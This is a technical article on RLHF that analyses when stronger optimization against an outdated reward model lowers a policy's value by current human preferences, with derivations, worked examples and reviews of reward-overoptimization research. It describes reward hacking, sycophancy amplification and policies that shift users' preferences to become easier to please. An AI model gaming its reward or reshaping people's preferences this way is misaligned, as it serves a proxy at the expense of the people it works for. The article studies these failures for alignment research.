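# Whether stronger optimization against an outdated reward estimate increases the loss of value

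## An out-of-date reward estimate and the policy trained on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect the judgements, fit a scoring function to them, and then train the system to give answers that score well. If people change their minds after the judgements are collected, the scoring function reflects what they used to want, and training improves the system by that older standard. Does harder training then make the system worse by people's current standard, and does keeping the system close to where it started help? Both questions have fairly exact answers, but explaining them requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

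### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the process is in some state $s$ and an agent picks an action $a$. The agent receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and a sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F.

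The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. There is a second way to write the same quantity. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. These shares sum to one, and

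$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy and the environment. Changing the reward without changing the policy therefore leaves the weights unchanged.

Language models usually need a much simpler setup than this. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, and rewards are not discounted. For one prompt, the value is $V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$, the average reward of the answers. The multi-step version is needed for long conversations and for agents that act many times in a row.

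### From old comparisons to a fixed reward

Developers cannot write down the reward of an answer directly, so they estimate it by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They assume a rule that links these choices to rewards, most often the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 1/2 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as $r(a)-r(b)$ grows. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the rule depends only on differences in reward, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference between them.

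Developers then train the policy, normally keeping the reward model fixed. For InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and then about 31,000 to train the policy against it. Developers can update the reward model between rounds, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining it with the updated language model and new human feedback. Within a round, though, the policy is still optimized against an estimate based on preferences collected earlier. That estimate may also obscure differences between people's preferences, since most pipelines fit a single reward model to pooled preference data, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026).

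Call the snapshot the stale reward, $\hat r$, and the reward that expresses preferences as they are now the current reward, $r$. The drift is the difference, action by action:

$$d(a) = r(a) - \hat r(a), \qquad \varepsilon = \max_a |d(a)|.$$

From here on, the value of a policy means its value under $r$, a choice that people can dispute. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order some. Judging by $r$ means following her later request. In some cases that looks wrong, and algebra about drift can't settle them.

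### Drift, noise and mismatch

A reward estimate can be wrong today although nobody has changed their mind. Two other errors look much like drift from the outside.

Estimation noise comes from having too few comparisons, or inconsistent ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions, and repeated some of the pairs. On average, participants reversed their choice on a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair was hard. Some seemed to have moved to a simpler rule for deciding, while others just fluctuated, perhaps from tiredness or lapses of attention. A reversed answer is therefore weak evidence of drift. Conversely, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that training methods which assume fixed preferences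 treat real change as label noise. If people preferred B for a year and then C for a year, their pooled answers would look like indecision.

Distribution mismatch arises because the reward model learned from an earlier policy's answers, and training makes the policy produce different ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that stronger optimization may lead the policy to produce more responses unlike those that people labelled. Unfamiliar prompts cause similar trouble, even when labellers' preferences have not changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often led to instability or even training collapse, and that this stage of training used only prompts from the reward model's own dataset.

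Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the reward model's error on the policy's answers by its root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy leaves that distribution. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and some answer makes up 5 percent of the training data. A policy that always gives this answer has a coefficient of $\sqrt{1/0.05}\approx 4.5$, so the reward model could be off by 0.45 on that answer and still have a root-mean-square error of 0.1. They call the gap between the reward model's training data and the policy's current answers "reward shift". The term does not refer to changes in what people want.

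In general machine learning terms, drift is a concept shift and mismatch is a covariate shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in the relationship between features and outcomes, while covariate shift is a change in the features alone. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a changed reward mechanism and poor data coverage that arises when an ordinary policy update moves the policy.

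The errors can be told apart by what would fix them. More comparisons of the same kind from the original period would fix noise but do little for mismatch. Mismatch requires comparisons of the new answers, which the original labellers could have supplied at the original date. Neither kind of comparison fixes drift, which requires asking people again.

In symbols, write $r_{\text{old}}$ for the reward that was true when people made the comparisons. Then

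$$r-\hat r = (r-r_{\text{old}}) + (r_{\text{old}}-\hat r).$$

The first bracket represents change in people, and the second represents noise and mismatch together. To study change by itself, we can assume the second bracket is zero, so that the estimate was exactly right on the day developers fitted it. Much of the algebra would hold for an error of any origin, but the origin affects where the error is likely to occur. Mismatch is concentrated in answers the old policy rarely gave, because nobody labelled them, while change in people can cause errors in even the most common answers.

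### Assuming that the system did not cause the change

A second assumption is that preferences changed for reasons outside the system. Son and colleagues list such reasons as new information, a different mix of people answering the questions, social influence and cultural trends. Under this assumption, $r$ is the same function whichever policy the developers train, so comparing two policies by $r$ makes sense.

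The assumption that preferences change independently of the system is often doubtful. Recommendation systems shape their users' tastes, and chatbots may too. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the data at time $t$ as a mixture, $(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$, where the first part responds to the deployed model $\theta$ and the second drifts on its own. Independent preferences correspond to $\alpha_t = 1$, but Lee and Zrnic argue that shift in practice is rarely entirely of one kind. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption and lets users' preferences and a repeatedly retrained model change each other.

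A policy that can alter $r$ might satisfy current preferences because it has made people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show that several natural training objectives reward such influence. The assumption that the policy does not alter $r$ is most plausible when developers train a policy today on comparisons from a year ago and have not yet released it.

### The KL-regularized policy

Training starts from some existing model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To stop the new policy from running too far from it, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

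$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance. It grows quickly when $\pi$ puts a lot of probability on answers that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives, and it is infinite if $\pi$ uses an answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use some penalty of this kind. The reference is often the instruction-tuned model from before RLHF, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of training. The penalty is a fixed anchor if the reference never changes, and a moving anchor if the reference is the policy from the previous round.

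Let $\lambda>0$ be the optimization strength, the inverse of the penalty's weight. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution takes three lines. Multiply by $\lambda$, which does not move the maximum, and gather everything under one logarithm:

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(a)}}.$$

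The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Divide it by its sum, $Z_\lambda=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\lambda\hat r(a)}$, and name the result

$$\pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(a)}}{Z_\lambda}.$$

The objective is now $\log Z_\lambda-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. So the KL-regularized policy $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique optimum. In a problem with many steps, the same form holds in each state, with $\hat r$ replaced by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of later steps, net of penalties.

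The two limits are easiest to see from the ratio of two answers:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(a)}{\pi_\lambda(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{\lambda(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}.$$

As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the exponential goes to one and the policy approaches the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, an answer with a higher stale reward becomes arbitrarily more likely than one with a lower stale reward, however rare it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy therefore approaches the greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest stale reward. If several answers tie for the highest, they share the probability in the same proportions as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives has probability zero for every finite $\lambda$, so the greedy policy chooses only among answers that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can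 give.

Loss can be measured in two ways. A policy's regret is how much less value it has under $r$ than the best possible policy. Its staleness loss is only the value lost by optimizing $\hat r$ instead of $r$ at the same $\lambda$.

The symbol $\beta$ has two opposite meanings in the literature. Lambert and Tang and colleagues use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, so $\beta=1/\lambda$ and a large $\beta$ means weaker optimization. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give the penalty the weight $1/\beta$, so their $\beta$ equals $\lambda$ and a large $\beta$ means stronger optimization. A setting of $\beta=0.1$ is therefore $\lambda=10$ under the first convention and $\lambda=0.1$ under the second. Other symbols vary too. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*,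 write $\eta$ for $\lambda$, Son and colleagues write $\tau$ for $1/\lambda$, and Lambert also writes $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ for $1/\lambda$. A value of $\lambda$ also means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving $\lambda$ leaves the policy unchanged.

### One prompt, three answers

The rest of the argument uses an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The starting model usually gives A, gives B about a third of the time, and rarely gives C, the answer people liked best when they made the comparisons.

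| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Stale reward $\hat r$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Current reward, "collapse" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Current reward, "mild fall" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Current reward, "old default falls" | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The first two rows determine the trained policy at every strength. At $\lambda=5$, the three weights $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{5\hat r(a)}$ are 1.63, 11.59 and 7.42. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.08, 0.56 and 0.36. B's probability rises until $\lambda$ is near 3.7 and then falls, and C overtakes it near $\lambda=6.5$. In the greedy limit, C has all the probability, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is $\log 20\approx 3.0$.

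The last three rows are alternative versions of what people want now, and none of them is used in training. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the old labellers chose C over B about 57 percent of the time. After the collapse, people would do so only 35 percent of the time, so B is now preferred. After the mild fall, they would still choose C 52 percent of the time. In the last case, people have grown tired of A but value B and C as before. The collapse has $\varepsilon=0.9$, and the other two cases have $\varepsilon=0.2$. The mild fall affects C, the answer the reference policy gives least often, while the last case affects A, the answer it gives most often.

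## What it means for stronger optimization to amplify the loss

Stronger optimization against a stale reward can lower the policy's current value, widen the gap between its average stale reward and its current value, and increase the staleness loss defined earlier. These effects do not always occur together.

These three outcomes call for different responses. If current value falls as $\lambda$ rises, developers should have stopped sooner. Regret then rises by the same amount, because the value of the best policy does not depend on $\lambda$. If only the gap between estimated and current value widens, the policy is still improving, but developers expect too much of it. If the loss from using outdated comparisons rises, new comparisons have become more valuable, but the old ones may still be worth optimizing against.

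In the collapse case, where people have turned against C, all three eventually get worse:

| Optimization strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 2 | 3.4 | 10 | greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised (average stale reward) | 0.415 | 0.575 | 0.678 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Delivered (current value) | 0.370 | 0.451 | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.100 |
| Gap | 0.045 | 0.124 | 0.209 | 0.665 | 0.900 |
| Price of staleness | 0 | 0.046 | 0.105 | 0.439 | 0.600 |

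Current value rises from 0.37 to a peak of about 0.47 near $\lambda=3.4$, falls below its starting level just above $\lambda=7$, and ends at 0.10. The gap and the price both grow from the start. At $\lambda=2$ the gap has nearly tripled, but slightly stronger optimization would still raise current value.

### When current value falls

A short calculation shows where the peak comes from. Since $\log\pi_\lambda(a)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\lambda\hat r(a)-\log Z_\lambda$, and the derivative of $\log Z_\lambda$ is the average stale reward under $\pi_\lambda$,

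$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(a)}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda(a)\big(\hat r(a)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat r]\big).$$

Answers with above-average stale reward gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by the current reward and summing over answers gives the slope of current value:

$$\frac{dV(\pi_\lambda)}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r).$$

More optimization against the stale reward increases the current reward as long as the two are positively correlated among the answers the policy gives now. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the same relationship for any bounded property of an answer in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs, but the property can also be the current reward.

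In the collapse case, the covariance is 0.047 at $\lambda=0$, 0.027 at $\lambda=2$, zero just below $\lambda=3.4$ and $-0.034$ at $\lambda=10$. Both rewards stay fixed, but the covariance changes because the policy shifts towards different answers. The reference policy mostly gives A or B, and both rewards score B above A. By $\lambda=10$, the policy almost never gives A, and its answers are mostly B or C, which the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

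The test is therefore local. A healthy correlation among the reference policy's answers does not license an arbitrarily large $\lambda$. Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for the total change since the start:

$$V(\pi_\lambda)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r,\,e^{\lambda\hat r}\big)}{Z_\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the exponential puts more weight on the highest stale rewards, so a few rare answers can reverse the sign, as C does with a reference probability of 0.05.

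If the drift leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, the covariance cannot be negative, because $r$ and $\hat r$ rise together. Current value then never falls with $\lambda$, however large the drift. With many prompts, the slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A correlation pooled across prompts can mislead because it also reflects differences between easy and hard prompts, which training cannot exploit.

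### When the gap or the price grows

The same derivative applies to the promised reward, with $\hat r$ in both places, so its slope is the variance of $\hat r$ under $\pi_\lambda$. Subtracting the slope of current value gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,(\text{gap})=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r)-\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r)=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r)\,(1-b_\lambda),$$

where $b_\lambda=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r)/\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r)$ is the slope of a regression line that predicts current reward from stale reward. The gap grows whenever $b_\lambda$ is below one, while current value falls only when $b_\lambda$ is below zero. Between zero and one, the policy improves by less than the stale reward indicates. The collapse case starts there, with $b_0\approx0.64$.

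A gap can also exist without growing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that exceeds the true reward by the same constant for every answer, and so still ranks the answers correctly.

In the other two versions of the running example, current value rises with stronger optimization, whether the gap grows or shrinks. In the mild fall, C drops from 1.0 to 0.8 but stays the best answer. Current value rises steadily from 0.405 to 0.8, even though the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.2. When the old default A falls instead, $b_0$ is about 1.35. The gap shrinks from 0.12 to zero as training moves probability away from A, and current value rises from 0.295 to 1.

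The gap in value between training on the current reward and training on the outdated one changes less predictably with optimization strength. Training on the current reward at the same strength would produce a policy $\pi^{r}_\lambda$ whose value has slope $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{r}_\lambda}(r)$ in $\lambda$, so the gap grows when this variance exceeds $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r)$. When the old default falls, the gap is 0.064 at $\lambda=3.4$ and returns to zero for the greedy policy, because C has the highest reward under both.

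In the mild fall, the loss of value from training on the stale reward is slightly negative, about $-0.02$ at $\lambda=3.4$. The stale reward exaggerates C's lead, which pushes the policy further toward C, still the best answer. Training on the current reward at the same $\lambda$ maximizes value minus a KL penalty, so it can end with less value and a smaller penalty. When the penalty is included, the loss from staleness is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi^{r}_\lambda)/\lambda$, which cannot be negative.

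### Gaussian rewards produce no peak

With many possible answers, a natural first model is that the stale and current rewards of answers drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are jointly Gaussian, with standard deviations $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$.

Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{\lambda\hat r}$ shifts the mean of $\hat r$ by $\lambda\hat\sigma^2$ and leaves its variance unchanged. The mean of $r$ moves along the regression line, whose slope is $\rho\sigma/\hat\sigma$, and so rises by $\lambda\rho\sigma\hat\sigma$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is $K=\lambda^2\hat\sigma^2/2$, so $\lambda\hat\sigma=\sqrt{2K}$ and

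$$V(\pi_\lambda)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

In this model, the age of the reward estimate matters only through its effect on $\rho$ and $\sigma$. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the policy has moved by $K=8$. The predicted gain under the stale reward is 4, but the actual gain is 3.6 if the correlation is 0.9 and 2.4 if it is 0.6. The gap between predicted and actual gain grows with $K$, as does the loss from using the stale reward, but stronger optimization still increases value in both cases. If the correlation is negative, value falls as $\lambda$ increases from 0, so $\lambda=0$ is best. Value never rises and then falls, whatever the correlation.

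Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar result for an optimizer that selects differently, keeping only answers whose score exceeds a threshold. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) With a Gaussian goal, and Gaussian errors that vary less than the goal does, the average goal value among the surviving answers grows in proportion to the threshold, even though the correlation between score and goal among them shrinks to zero. They call this case benign. A weak correlation among top-scoring answers therefore doesn't prove that optimization has gone too far, because even a small positive covariance means improvement.

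The absence of a peak depends on the regression line staying straight up to the highest stale rewards. In the collapse case, current reward rises with stale reward from A to B and then drops at C, so the line bends. A peak appears only if people have changed their minds about high-scoring answers in particular, or if extreme errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

### One peak or several

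Developers can also optimize a reward without training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they draw $n$ answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score, so a larger $n$ means stronger optimization. In the collapse case, the current value of best-of-$n$ peaks at 0.53 at $n=5$ and falls below the reference policy's 0.37 at $n=16$. This peak is higher than the KL-regularized policy's because best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, which makes A rare before C dominates.

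*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true reward can change as inference-time optimization gets stronger. It can keep improving, improve and then decline (which the paper calls "reward hacking"), decline and then improve ("reward grokking"), or decline from the start.

The mild fall fits the improving pattern, and the collapse fits reward hacking. Wahi illustrates each harmful pattern with an example that has five possible answers. When the score is too high for two rare answers, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 along the KL-regularized path, then falls to 0.40 by $\lambda=20$. When the score is too high for the most common answer, true reward falls as optimization increasingly favours that answer.

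Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that these four shapes are the only possibilities. Its conditions concern the family of policies. Roughly, stronger optimization must always shift probability toward higher scores, which both best-of-$n$ and the KL-regularized policy do. As printed, the theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. That is too generous, as four answers are enough to show:

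| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reference weight (before normalizing) | $1$ | $e^{-2}$ | $e^{-8}$ | $e^{-18}$ |
| Current reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At strength $\lambda$, the four answers have weights $1$, $e^{\lambda-2}$, $e^{2\lambda-8}$ and $e^{3\lambda-18}$. As $\lambda$ increases, each answer in turn has the largest weight. Current value is about 0.12 at $\lambda=0$, 0.79 at $\lambda=4$, 0.21 at $\lambda=8$ and 0.88 at $\lambda=12$, so it rises, falls and rises again, which matches none of the four shapes.

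The proof relies on a rule about sign changes. If we multiply a function of the score by a suitable family of weights and sum over scores, the sum changes sign no more often as the optimization strength varies than the function does as the score varies. The rule holds for a fixed function, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the true reward multiplied by a factor that depends on the optimization strength.

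The same rule does give a correct theorem with one more assumption. Let $w(s)$ be the reference probability of a stale score $s$, and let $h(s)$ be the average current reward of answers with that score. For any constant $c$,

$$V(\pi_\lambda)-c=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\sum_s w(s)\,\big(h(s)-c\big)\,e^{\lambda s}.$$

Suppose $h$ has a single peak, so that current reward rises with stale score up to some point and falls afterwards. Then, for any constant $c$, the sign of $h(s)-c$ follows all or part of the sequence negative, positive, negative as $s$ increases. By the sign-change rule, the sign of $V(\pi_\lambda)-c$ also follows all or part of this sequence as $\lambda$ increases. Current value therefore crosses any level at most once on the way up and once on the way down, so it has at most one peak. *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011) sets out both steps in general form.

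Khalaf and colleagues assume that the weights are totally positive of order 2, a condition on determinants built from the weights, but two sign changes require a stronger condition. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) quotes a theorem by Samuel Karlin in which order $k$ covers functions with at most $k-1$ sign changes, so a single peak needs order 3. The exponential weights $e^{\lambda s}$ satisfy the condition at every order, as *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019) notes, so the KL-regularized policy qualifies. Multiplying by the reference probabilities doesn't affect this result, because the rule allows any positive weight. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024) states this form of the rule for integrals.

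The correction matters for tuning $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm searches for the strength at which the derivative of true reward is zero. For soft best-of-$n$, which picks among $n$ sampled answers with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$, this is again where the covariance is zero. If value rises to a single peak, the search finds it. In the four-answer example, it could instead return the local minimum near $\lambda=8$. The algorithm also needs true scores for a sample of answers. For a stale reward, that means asking people again, although a modest sample may be enough to learn the sign of the covariance.

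### Measured curves

The experiments that trace such curves vary the reward model's accuracy but not its age. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people, and a smaller proxy learns from the gold model's choices. The gold model stays the same throughout, so the preferences it represents never change. An experiment on age would keep the proxy and replace the gold model.

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with models of the GPT-3 generation. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they held out a tenth. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gold reward rose and then fell, and with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ two simple formulas fitted the curves:

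$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the formula then predicted the results at $n=60{,}000$. Using larger proxies or training them on more comparisons raised gold reward and weakened its decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned little.

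They attribute the two terms to different errors. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, gold reward would keep rising indefinitely, but more slowly, as in the Gaussian case above. Noise therefore lowers $\alpha$. They expect the decline, and so $\beta$, to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, the mismatch described earlier. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that refitting the proxy in $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. Refitting repairs the mismatch but does not reduce the loss from noise.

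In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, answers have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt, and the policy learns from $M$ comparisons. Its gain over the reference policy is then at most

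$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ follows from an inequality relating averages to KL divergence, which bounds the gain by $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t>0$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the earlier Gaussian formula with perfect correlation. The limit from $M$ holds because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. The best of $N$ Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, so the limit grows only as the square root of $\log M$.

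A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit. In the model it need not do harm either, because when the proxy equals the best estimate of each reward given the data, the true reward matches the proxy reward on average.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any optimization strength.

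For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variance, against 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The same curve explained 97 to 99 percent in all the noiseless settings and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy labels. This is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent in the first setting and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The fits describe only the height of the peak, not the descent beyond it. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the rewards were skewed toward bad answers, so they were not quite Gaussian.

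The law suggests how the age and number of comparisons trade off. Suppose the comparisons reflect old rewards whose correlation with current ones is $\rho$, and that both are Gaussian with the same variance. The policy learns about current rewards only through the old ones, so its gain in current reward is $\rho$ times its gain in old reward. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. If $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.9, offsetting the loss with more old comparisons requires multiplying $\log M$ by $1/0.81$. Starting from 300,000, this takes nearly 6 million comparisons and a KL budget large enough to use them.

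That calculation treats all answers alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors about the top-scoring answers matter most. They rescale rewards so that both gold and proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and let the proxy scramble the order. If $g(u)$ is the gold reward of the answer to which the proxy gives score $u$, the KL-regularized policy has gold value

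$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{\lambda u}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{\lambda u}\,du}.$$

The scrambling does not affect the KL divergence, and the weight $e^{\lambda u}$ determines how much each error contributes to the loss. At $\lambda=10$, an error at the top score weighs about 150 times as much as one at the median.

Zhang and colleagues computed the curves for several kinds of scrambling. A proxy that reverses the order of the best answers can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks the top 10 percent correctly comes close to the best achievable curve at moderate KL divergence, even if it misjudges everything else. The severity of the collapse depends on which answers the proxy scores highest. If the proxy only reverses the order within the top tenth, the greedy policy still gives an answer at the 90th percentile. C in the running example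 does much more damage because the highest-scoring answer has become the worst one.

Khalaf and colleagues obtained a related result with 60,000 sampled answers to one prompt. They made the proxy disagree with the true reward only on its top 5 percent of answers. From about $n=50$ onward, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved roughly 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$.

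To test the idea in training, Zhang and colleagues scored answers with rubrics (lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria) and refined the rubrics by comparing pairs of very good answers. Refining on four such pairs raised the rubrics' accuracy on strong answers from 40.3 to 49.2 percent, counting ties as errors. Accuracy on weaker answers rose only from 66.2 to 68.9 percent. On medical prompts, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7 to 31.4 percent.

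In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on rubrics refined with several varied pairs held their gains for much longer. But accuracy on strong answers does not fully explain performance. Rubrics refined on a more varied set of answers were slightly less accurate on strong answers, at 47.9 percent, but still produced the best medical model, with a win rate of 34.4 percent.

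## What a limit on the size of the change guarantees

In every case so far, the outcome depended on which answers people had changed their minds about. Developers seldom know which answers those are, but they may know roughly how much people have changed, for instance by asking a small sample some of the old questions again. They may then be willing to assume that no reward has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. Textbook guarantees for acting on a wrong reward start from this assumption. They limit the loss, but the limit hardly depends on optimization strength.

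Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if people were evenly split between two answers, and the first answer's reward then rises by $\varepsilon$ while the second's falls by $\varepsilon$, the share who prefer the first becomes $\sigma(2\varepsilon)$. So $\varepsilon=0.2$ allows an even split to become about 60–40, and $\varepsilon=0.9$ allows about 86–14.

### The simulation lemma for rewards

Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's value under the current reward, as before, and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its value under the stale reward. Changing only the reward leaves the occupancy measure as it was, so subtracting one value from the other gives

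$$V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The weights $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ sum to one, so the sum is an average of the drift, and an average of numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ lies in the same range. Therefore

$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

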